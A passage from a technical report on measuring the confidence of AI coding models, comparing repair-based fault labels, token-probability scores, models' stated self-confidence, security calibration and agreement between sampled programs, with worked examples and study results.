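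| RepoCod sample | 151 | 65 | 44.1 (28%) | 84 | 135.4 (64%) |

Model repairs involve much smaller edits than reference solutions because they start from the faulty program, while a reference solution may take a completely different approach. Harder problems may also explain part of the difference, since the researchers used reference solutions only for programs that neither model could repair.

The reference solutions matter most for RepoCod, the benchmark closest to ordinary software work. They supplied 84 of the 149 patches for GPT-4o's programs there and about four fifths of all the tokens marked as edited. A token marked as edited in this benchmark is therefore often one that differs from what one developer wrote.

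### A second set of repair labels

Klassert built similar labels for LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, with up to ten programs per problem. Klassert gave the problem and the faulty program to Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from NVIDIA, with instructions to make minimal edits, and allowed up to four attempts at a repair. Klassert accepted the first repair that passed the tests, whereas Gros and Devanbu compared several and kept the smallest. The labels exclude changes to comments and whitespace.

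The share of lines labelled faulty depends heavily on which programs the dataset includes:

| Programs included | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs and those with one to three faulty lines | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Correct programs and all repaired ones | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Repaired programs only | 41.6% | 17.1% |

For Qwen3-Coder, an edit probability of 10% would thus be about eight times the average in the first row but only a quarter of the average in the last. A tool used only on programs that have failed their tests needs different probabilities from one that reviews all new code.

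The high share in the last row also suggests that many failures are more than small slips. Repairs changed 43% of the tokens in Qwen3-Coder's failing programs, close to the 46% that Gros and Devanbu found for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. When a program uses the wrong algorithm, the error isn't confined to a single line, and a repair may have to replace much of the program. Some of the changes may be unnecessary, though. Klassert notes that a repair model may rename variables or restructure code despite its instructions.

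### How far can the labels be trusted?

Klassert checked 100 labelled programs by hand, and the labels matched the bug's location in nearly 90% of cases. Repair labels would still have some problems even if every repair were minimal.

**Several repairs can be equally small.** The circular-shift program from the start of this report wrongly reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits. Changing `>=` to `>` on the third line fixes this. Changing the fourth line to `return digits[::-1] if shift > len(digits) else digits` instead also fixes it. Each repair changes one line, so Gros and Devanbu's rule of choosing the fewest changed lines doesn't determine which one to use. The label will still mark one of these lines as faulty and the other as correct.

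This limits the score of even an ideal method. If both repairs are equally likely, the method gives each of the two lines a 50% chance of an edit and the other three lines 0%. Its Brier score is 0.1 whichever repair the researchers keep. Predicting the base rate of one in five for every line would score 0.16, so the method's Brier skill score is only 0.375.

**Missing code has no token to mark.** If a function consists of `return sum(values) / len(values)`, it crashes on an empty list, and a repair might insert a check above that line. Gros and Devanbu's rule marks the token after the insertion, so the `return` line counts as faulty even though it doesn't need to change. Klassert also assigns insertions to the next line, and most of the labelling errors in the manual check involved insertions. A warning next to the gap still helps a reviewer, but a method that judges the `return` line itself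 correct will be marked wrong.

**Discarding unrepaired programs makes the model look more accurate.** Gros and Devanbu discarded 827 programs, 810 of them from LiveCodeBench, which has no reference solutions to use when repair fails. GPT-4o solved 34% of the LiveCodeBench problems, but 55% of the programs that remain are correct. The discarded programs were probably harder to fix than the incorrect ones that remain, so a method calibrated on this dataset could be too confident about code for difficult problems.

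Klassert's data have the same gap. In a pilot with 1,000 failing programs, Nemotron repaired 80%, but the final counts imply a repair rate of only about half for Qwen3-Coder and about a third for gpt-oss.

**Weak tests miss faults, and choosing the smallest repair can make this worse.** Even when a faulty program fails the tests, the smallest repair that passes may fix only what the tests check. In the base 7 exercise, that repair would delete the extra "0", and the labels would not mark the unhandled edge case.

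Functional tests can also miss security problems. In the HiLDe study, 70 of 72 solutions passed their tests, yet every password-storing program written with the ordinary assistant used insecure hashing. Labels based on those tests would mark the insecure hashing line as correct in any program that passed.

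## How much do token probabilities reveal?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so looking for faults among the low-probability tokens takes little extra computation. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) tested this idea before today's code models existed, using a statistical language model to score about 8,300 bug-fixing changes from ten Java projects. Buggy code tended to be less predictable than other code, and it became more predictable once fixed. Reading the least predictable lines first found about as many bugs for the same amount of code read as using two established bug-finding tools.

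But people had written that code, and a separate model scored it. When a model scores its own code, it has usually picked each token because that token was likely, so many of its mistakes also have high probabilities.

### A five-token line

Suppose the circular-shift program stored its faulty comparison in a variable, with `n` as the number of digits:

```python
flip = shift >= n
```

The model might give the five tokens these probabilities:

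| Token | `flip` | `=` | `shift` | `>=` | `n` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Several methods can turn these probabilities into one score for the line. The last column shows what the scores would be if the model had written the correct operator, `>`, with a probability of 0.4.

| Score | Calculation | With `>=` (wrong) | With `>` (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
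| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean | product^(1/n) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | lowest pᵢ | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Scores for the same line range from 0.10 to 0.73. None of the four scores is higher for the correct version, and the lowest token probability falls on `flip`, even though it is a good name.

A single unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that the geometric mean is sensitive to small probabilities and the arithmetic mean to large ones. If the probability of `flip` fell to 0.01, the geometric mean would drop from 0.63 to 0.35, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.73 to 0.69.

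Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens at one position:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so researchers often rescale these to add up to 1 and calculate their entropy. If five names each had a probability of 0.2, the entropy at `flip` would be 1.61. At the operator, where the two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.67. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so it is the same for `>=` and `>`. A program's score can be the average or highest entropy across its tokens. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages the five highest values, because averaging over the whole program dilutes the effect of the few tokens that decide whether it works.

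Multiplying token probabilities also penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.95 for five tokens, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. The geometric mean is 0.99 in all three cases. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) notes that this only partly solves the problem, because length-normalised scores can still match output quality poorly. Length also affects the minimum token probability, because a longer program has more places where an unusual name can lower it.

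The choice of score can matter a lot. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI and Google models on 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.58 and the minimum 0.76. For GPT-4o's Python programs, the geometric mean was slightly better (0.73 against 0.71). A score based on the position with the highest entropy was the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

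That entropy score also varied by language, reaching 0.77 to 0.80 on Python but only 0.63 to 0.67 on Java. On SQL, the geometric mean was close to guessing for two Gemini models (0.53 and 0.55). Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax makes tokens predictable whether or not the query is right. They scored one program per problem, so even the good results may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty.

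### Unlikely names and likely mistakes

If the five possible names for the variable each have a probability of 0.2, and the rest of the line has a probability of 0.51 whichever name is used, each version of the line has a probability of about 0.10, but together they have 0.51. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this effect in natural language, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability even when either would be correct.

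One remedy is to raise the probability of a token when many others are plausible. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds a larger offset to the token's log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), when more continuations seem valid. An offset of 2 would raise the 0.2 for `flip` to 0.65. But the spread of probabilities doesn't show whether the alternatives do the same thing, as the five names do but `>` and `>=` don't. A correction based on the spread can therefore also raise the score of a wrong operator.

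The opposite problem arises when a mistake is common in the code a model learned from. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested Codex and similar models on places where programmers had introduced and later fixed a single-statement bug. The models reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix.

Even so, token probabilities can be accurate forecasts of the next token. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex's token probabilities were well calibrated when a token counted as correct only if it matched the original code. The probabilities were much less reliable for predicting whether a whole line or function would pass its tests.

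### An early study of three coding tasks

Spiess and colleagues' 2024 study was the first to examine this calibration problem across realistic code-generation tasks. It covered three models: GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. Each model wrote one answer at temperature 0 for three kinds of task:

- **Writing functions:** HumanEval and 880 problems from MBPP, the original version of MBPP+.
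- **Completing a line:** 1,988 functions from DyPyBench, a collection of 50 open-source Python projects with tests.
- **Repairing a line:** 120 bugs from Defects4J, which has tests, and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J, which has none, so a repair had to match the original fix exactly.

The researchers compared the product and arithmetic mean of the token probabilities with two reflective measures, which require asking the model about its answer. For the first, the model states its confidence as a number. The second, P(True), uses a true-or-false question and is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The researchers used the length of the answer as a baseline.

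Before rescaling, the expected calibration error of the two token-based measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52% of line completions with a mean token probability above 90% passed their tests. The overall pass rate was about 30%, so a high mean did indicate a better chance of passing, but it greatly overstated that chance.

The table shows the Brier skill score for GPT-3.5 before and after Platt scaling.

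| Measure | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP | Defects4J | ManySStuBs4J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.03 → 0.07 | −1.70 → 0.15 | −2.50 → 0.07 | −0.63 → −0.05 | −0.50 → 0.03 |
| Arithmetic mean | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 | −3.39 → −0.03 | −2.94 → 0.02 |
| True or false | −0.15 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.14 | −0.11 → 0.11 | −0.30 → 0.04 | −0.34 → 0.01 |
| Stated number | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −0.17 → 0.02 | −2.72 → −0.09 | −2.09 → 0.00 |
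| Length | −0.99 → 0.00 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.10 → 0.01 | −2.43 → −0.06 | −2.26 → 0.00 |

The product of the token probabilities did badly on whole functions at first. Multiplying so many probabilities gives a number close to zero, but GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the MBPP problems. Rescaling corrected the overall level of the estimates, which then had modest skill. That skill probably doesn't come from length alone, because the length baseline had almost none.

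No measure was best in every case. The product beat the mean after rescaling for GPT-3.5's functions, but the mean was better for Codex's (0.14 against 0.11 on HumanEval, and 0.12 against 0.06 on MBPP). Neither exceeded 0.03 for CodeGen2's functions. The true-or-false question worked for GPT-3.5's functions but not for its line completions, where both token-based measures had some skill. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which gave a small but consistent improvement.

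Adding examples to the true-or-false prompt gave the best result for line completion. Each prompt included five earlier completions, labelled true or false according to whether they passed their tests. With randomly chosen examples, the skill score was 0 after rescaling. With examples similar to the current task, it was 0.08 before rescaling and 0.15 after, about twice that of either token-based measure. This method requires a store of tested completions.

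### Single-pass and sampling measures

Uncertainty measures based on token probabilities need only one answer from the model. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of these measures with ones that need several answers. A later revision tests seven models, including GPT-4o and Meta's open model Code Llama, on HumanEval and MBPP.

The four single-pass measures were the average and maximum of the tokens' negative log probabilities and of their entropies. Two others compared five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. The remaining six measured how much the answers changed when one token was replaced with its most likely alternatives and the model continued from there.

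Single-pass measures came first in only three of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and sampling did best overall. The single-pass results varied widely. The maximum negative log probability had an AUROC of 0.91 for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, though from a sample of 40 problems, and 0.36 for the open model CodeQwen1.5 on MBPP. The score of 0.36 means that programs with a very unlikely token were more often correct.

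Huang and colleagues found that obvious errors were easier to detect than subtle ones. The best AUROC was 0.095 higher on average in a test where all the faulty programs had broken syntax than in one where they all ran but gave wrong results. A compiler or interpreter can already find broken syntax, so an AUROC that includes such programs overstates how much a measure helps with the remaining errors.

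### Does any measure work everywhere?

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examined two classification tasks, which are simpler than code generation because the model only has to label existing code. The study fine-tuned seven models, from the small CodeBERT to 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, but did not test code generation.

| | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
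|---|---|---|
| Code | 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects | 33,822 C and C++ functions from a contest site |
| Labels | Vulnerable or clean | No defect, wrong output, timeout or runtime error |
| Accuracy of the seven models | 60–64% | 76–85% |
| ECE before correction | 1.8–48.7% | Up to 72.1% |
| AUARC before correction, many measures | 0.681–0.754 | 0.885–0.927 |

AUARC is the average accuracy of the remaining predictions as a system rejects more of its least confident ones. Random rejection would give roughly the model's ordinary accuracy. CodeBERT's accuracy on vulnerability detection was 0.63, but its AUARC was about 0.75 with several uncertainty measures, so those measures ranked its predictions usefully.

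The study compared 13 uncertainty measures. Some used label probabilities, while others compared repeated runs or separately trained copies of a model. None was reliable across both tasks and all seven models. Three standard corrections, including Platt scaling, often improved calibration but barely changed which predictions a system would accept. For CodeBERT's entropy on vulnerability detection, one correction cut the ECE from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the AUARC stayed at about 0.754.

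In defect prediction, the same correction reduced the ECE of scores based on mutual information, another entropy measure, to below 1%, but their AUARC was only 0.772 to 0.843, about what random rejection would achieve.

Each label has a single probability, so neither competing names nor the way a score combines tokens can explain these results. Confidence can therefore be unreliable even without those problems, but the results don't show how large the error is for generated programs.

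The same researchers studied generation separately in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026). They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, comparing 17 measures, some of which use several samples. The best measure varied across models and benchmarks, and its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.70. Perplexity, which ranks programs the same way as the geometric mean, had AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.67.

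Token probabilities are a weak signal of correctness because each token can fit the program's approach even when that approach is wrong. In one example, the task required comparing every pair of items in a list, but the faulty program compared only neighbouring items. Its mean token probability was similar to that of a correct solution.

The averages were close in general. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared passing and failing programs for each model on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, which makes 12 combinations. In ten of them, passing programs had the higher mean token probability, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. The other two, both on BigCodeBench, went the other way:

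| Benchmark and model | Mean, passing | Mean, failing | Lowest 10% of tokens, passing | Lowest 10% of tokens, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| MBPP+, OpenCoder | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

Looking only at the least likely tokens widened both the gap on HumanEval+ and the reversed gaps on BigCodeBench. CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder solved just 6.5% and 8.2% of the BigCodeBench tasks, so the reversal may come from a common failure, such as repetitive output, that has high token probabilities.

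These differences matter to a team that accepts only the programs with the highest confidence scores. On MBPP+, keeping the top 10% of CodeLlama's programs by mean probability raised the share that passed from 46% to 66%. On BigCodeBench, none of the top 10% passed for either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder. Platt scaling helped little, and the Brier skill score after it never exceeded 0.04 on MBPP+ or 0.02 on BigCodeBench.

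Further training can also shift the probabilities without making them more informative. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The mean token probability of its failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while the AUROC stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing (0.52 before, 0.51 after). A cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected the average failing program before tuning and accepted it afterwards.

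## How reliable is a model's own judgement of its code?

Token probabilities are computed while the model is writing a program. Reflective prompting has the model judge the program once it is finished. In *NeuroSym-Cal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect this judgement to add information, because the model chooses each token before it has written the rest of the program but can consider how all the parts fit together when it reviews the finished code.

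### Four ways to ask

A prompt about the circular-shift program could read:

```text
Below are a request and a program written for it.
[request and program]
Will the program pass every test of this request?
Mention any doubts briefly. On the last line, give the
probability that it will pass, from 0 to 1.
```

A model might answer that the third line also reverses the digits when the shift equals their number, which looks unintended, and end with 0.35. Small changes to the prompt produce the other forms of reflection:

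| Form | Possible reply | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the whole program | 0.35 | Text |
| Probability for each line | 0.98, 0.97, 0.40, 0.95, 0.90 | Text |
| Verdict | No | Text |
| P(True) | "True", with its probability | Token probabilities, or many repeated replies |

P(True) contains more information than a verdict. Suppose the model is asked to answer "True" or "False", and gives "True" a probability of 0.54, "False" 0.36 and all other tokens 0.10. The verdict is "True", and P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. An estimate of P(True) from 20 replies sampled at temperature 1 would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

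Reading P(True) from token probabilities also works badly when the model has reasoned in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that once a model has named its answer in its reasoning, the probabilities for the final answer mostly reflect that earlier statement. A confidence score that the model writes as a number doesn't have this problem, so the model can look for faults in its answer before giving the score.

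### One number for every line

Gros and Devanbu prompted models to state the probability that each line of code is correct and will stay unedited. The prompt contains the code, followed by the same code split into a list of lines. The model may discuss possible problems first, but must then give a list with exactly one number per line. The prompt repeats the required length and includes a warning against stopping early. Replies averaged 432 tokens for GPT-4o and 385 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so most of each reply was usually reasoning.

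About 96% of GPT-4o's replies and 98% of Qwen's had the right format. For the rest, Gros and Devanbu gave every line the dataset's base rate. For token-level predictions, they gave each token the estimate for its line, so this method can't distinguish a wrong operator from correct names on the same line. The raw estimates were too inaccurate to use without rescaling.

Liu, Wang and colleagues ask the model to rate the whole program from 0 to 100 and use 50 if they can't read the reply. This fallback needs no labelled data, but if only 20% of programs are correct, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for always predicting the base rate. The choice of fallback matters little when few replies fail, but it would matter for a model that often breaks the format.

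Liu, Wang and colleagues use a model's rating of its own code to correct a different signal, the agreement between ten sampled programs. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples looks certain. They observed that models rated such repeated mistakes lower on average than correct programs, although the ratings overlapped. Their method therefore uses a small network, trained on other problems, to lower the confidence when the samples agree but the rating is poor.

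### A test on three small models

In the ICML workshop paper *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared five uncertainty measures on HumanEval and BigCodeBench, using three models with between 1.3 and about 3 billion parameters. One measure was a confidence from 0 to 1 that the model stated in the same reply as its code. The others were mean token entropy, a score based on that entropy across reworded prompts, a probe on hidden states, and a measure the paper calls multi-sample P(True).

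Multi-sample P(True) had the strongest correlation with correctness, at 0.84 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.30 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Correlations for the other four methods ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 in absolute value. Rakasi and colleagues judged stated confidence unreliable for models this small.

Multi-sample P(True) is the share of several sampled programs that pass the tests, so despite its name, it involves no self-judgement. The same tests decide which programs count as correct. The high correlations therefore show that a model's success rate on a problem predicts its next result on that problem, not that the model can recognise its own mistakes. The measure also can't be computed without tests.

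Rakasi and colleagues also tested using an uncertainty estimate to decide when a model should try again. They used the probe because it takes little compute. Whenever the probe's uncertainty score exceeded a threshold, the model wrote a new program, up to five attempts. This lowered the pass rate in every HumanEval setup, by 3.2 to 9.7 percentage points. In the conference abstract, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues report losses in 11 of 12 setups across both benchmarks, while the full paper's abstract gives five of six. All the HumanEval changes are multiples of 1/31, so the test set apparently had 31 problems. Each loss was therefore only one to three programs, which makes the consistency of the losses better evidence than the size of any one of them.

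Retrying flagged programs can lower accuracy even when the uncertainty estimate contains some information. Suppose 60% of all programs are correct, but only 40% of the flagged ones are. If new attempts at the flagged problems succeed only 35% of the time, replacing the flagged programs makes the results worse. Retrying helps only when the new program is more likely to be correct than the old one, and a problem that was hard for the model the first time will often be hard again.

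Retrying until a program passed its tests raised the pass rate by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the same tests guided the retries and scored the results. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveyed self-correction in general and found that it works well with reliable external feedback. Apart from a few unusually suitable tasks, the survey found no successful examples that relied only on feedback from a prompted model.

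### Confidence that code is secure

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested the larger models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks designed to invite security flaws. The researchers then asked, in separate prompts, how likely each program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted the study's attacks.

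The models were very overconfident about whether their programs worked. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini and about 0.77 for Qwen. Qwen's average confidence that its programs worked was roughly 91%, but only 14% of them did. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that whether code runs depends on imports, settings and test conditions that the model doesn't have access to, while many security flaws are visible in the code.

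In the study's main results, the ECE for security was lower, at about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. But part of this error comes from a mismatch between the question and the label. The model was told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, yet every program that failed them was labelled insecure. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked and 14% both worked and were secure, so 39% of its working programs were secure. A model that answered the question perfectly would have stated 39% on average and still have been measured as 25 points overconfident. The measured gap was about 46 points, so the mismatch could account for roughly half of it.

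Scoring only the programs that pass their functional tests removes the mismatch. When Siddiq and colleagues did this, the ECE fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen. They recommend running functional tests before asking about security, although this meant excluding 46% to 86% of the programs. The remaining error is better evidence of overconfidence.

Asking the model to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence sometimes improved calibration a lot. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 at temperature 0 but below 0.1 at the highest temperatures. Even then, the confidence estimates were of little use for picking out secure programs. At temperature 1, their Brier score was about 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.107 from always stating the base rate of 12.2%.

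The models did much worse on 125 tasks from real repositories, where they had to write a patch for a known vulnerability in C, Java, PHP or Python. The table compares these with the self-contained tasks. (For the latter, this comparison in the study gives lower ECEs than the main results do.)

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, self-contained tasks | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
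| Secure, repository tasks | 16.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| ECE, self-contained tasks | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ECE, repository tasks | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Insecure but rated at least 80%, self-contained tasks | 16.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Insecure but rated at least 80%, repository tasks | 83.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o-mini rated almost every insecure repository patch at 80% or higher. Its patches were secure about as often as its self-contained programs, so their higher calibration error came mainly from higher confidence. The model may have been more confident because the task was to fix a vulnerability, which made any patch look secure. The study counted the many patches that failed to build as insecure, but the ECE was still about 0.5 among the patches that did build.

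Siddiq and colleagues also used stated confidence to choose programs for repair. They first recalibrated it on half of the self-contained tasks, using the code's risky function calls as extra evidence. Each model then had up to three attempts to fix each program whose estimated chance of being secure was below 50%. At most 2.4% of the flagged programs became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen broke about 70% of the previously working programs. The share of secure programs fell from 6.9% to 3.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 5.8% to 2.4% for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues attribute these results to weak repairs rather than the choice of programs, since the models often kept an unsafe function and only added checks around it.

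### Why stated confidence runs high

One explanation is that models' confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the task. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of general questions, none of them about code. Across the sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long found in people. If the same pattern holds for code, we would expect large overconfidence in the security study, where models rarely succeeded.

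Training may add to the problem, because developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. If people prefer answers that sound confident, this training rewards high confidence whether or not the answer is right.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They then traced which internal components were responsible in the cases where this preference fell sharply.

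In each model, a small set of components, mainly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect. Most were feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and a few were attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

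In further tests on one model, replacing its wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale. Substituting a different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 points, and substituting an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.7. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself has answered, true or false. If the same happens with code, a model would tend to trust a program because the model wrote it, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

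They then changed the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average from prompts containing the substituted answer. Steering subtracts part of the typical difference between the original and substituted prompts. The table shows the resulting ECE and the ECE after applying Platt scaling to the stated confidences.

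| Model and questions | Before | Mean ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Zhao and colleagues offer these interventions as evidence about what causes overconfidence. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the interventions in all four cases. Mean ablation may also have lowered the ECE partly by making the ratings more uniform. For Llama on PopQA, mean ablation had a lower ECE than moderate steering (0.018 against 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146).

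Overconfidence may be weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.48 for six other models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 for the reasoning models and 0.15 for the others.

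That question set, however, is very different from reviewing code. The model must guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they have already reached, and estimate the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the correct probability, and the model can judge how hard the question is from the width of the range. A programming request contains no similar clue that the resulting code will have a wrong operator. The reasoning models were also generally larger than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

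### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to state accurate probabilities. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score:

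R = z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at the same confidence and −0.04 at 0.2. As with the Brier score itself, a model gets the best expected result by stating its confidence honestly.

In practice, a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to maths questions from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They also proved that the training signal to give a particular value more or less often is at most proportional to how often the model already gives it. If a model gives 0.95 almost every time, it has few chances to learn that 0.3 would score higher on hard questions.

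In their experiment with Qwen3-8B, training with this reward lowered the ECE but did not improve the AUROC on the training questions. The trained model's success rate was 39 points lower on one set of maths problems than on another, yet its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

CalibSFT teaches the model to use the full range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins. The model writes 50 answers to each question, and an automatic checker marks them 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between its mark and the success rate on that question. If 20 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 0.4. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of these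 answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

The table shows averages over eight sets of maths questions, the subject of the training data, and eight sets of general questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
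| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely changed how well a model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The confidence reward improved this separation on both maths and general questions, and CalibSFT improved it further without lowering accuracy. The gains in AUROC were much smaller on general questions, so training on maths might not make a model much better at judging its own code. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate any coding tasks.

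Applying this method to code would require access to the model's weights, many sampled programs per problem and a reliable way to check whether each program is correct. Tests could be used for this, but if they missed a fault, the model would learn to be confident in a defective program.

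## What does agreement between samples reveal?

Asking a model about its own code works only if the model can recognise a mistake it has just made. Comparing several programs written for the same request does not require this. If some circular-shift programs use `>=` and others use `>`, the difference is visible without knowing which operator is right. Deciding which differences matter is harder, because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

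### Comparing the text

Comparing only the text of the samples takes the least compute. Suppose a model writes one program at temperature 0, which the user will see, and five more at temperature 0.8. A diff tool aligns each of the five with the first, and the confidence of each token in the first program is the share of the five that keep it. If three samples keep `>=` and two replace it with `>`, the token gets 0.6. A line's confidence can be the share of samples that keep all its tokens, so the line containing `>=` also gets 0.6 if its other tokens never change.

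Gros and Devanbu tested token differencing against their edit labels. They treat the samples as possible future versions of the code, where parts that stay the same in most versions are less likely to need an edit. Token differencing scores every token, whereas most sampling methods score only the whole program.

It also lowers the score of correct code that has an equally good alternative. The last line of the circular-shift program, `return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]`, could just as well be these two lines:

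```python
    i = len(digits) - shift
    return digits[i:] + digits[:i]
```

If four of the five samples use this version, the correct last line gets a confidence of 0.2, while the faulty third line still gets 0.6. A reviewer who starts with the lowest score will check the correct line before the faulty one.

Similarity scores for whole programs have the same weakness but are still somewhat informative. Bouchard and colleagues compared each model's main program for a problem with ten others sampled at temperature 1. CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording, syntax and data flow, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on LiveCodeBench's Python problems. Comparing embeddings, vectors that a code model computes from each program's text, gave 0.72 to 0.80. Perhaps models write more varied programs for problems that are hard for them.

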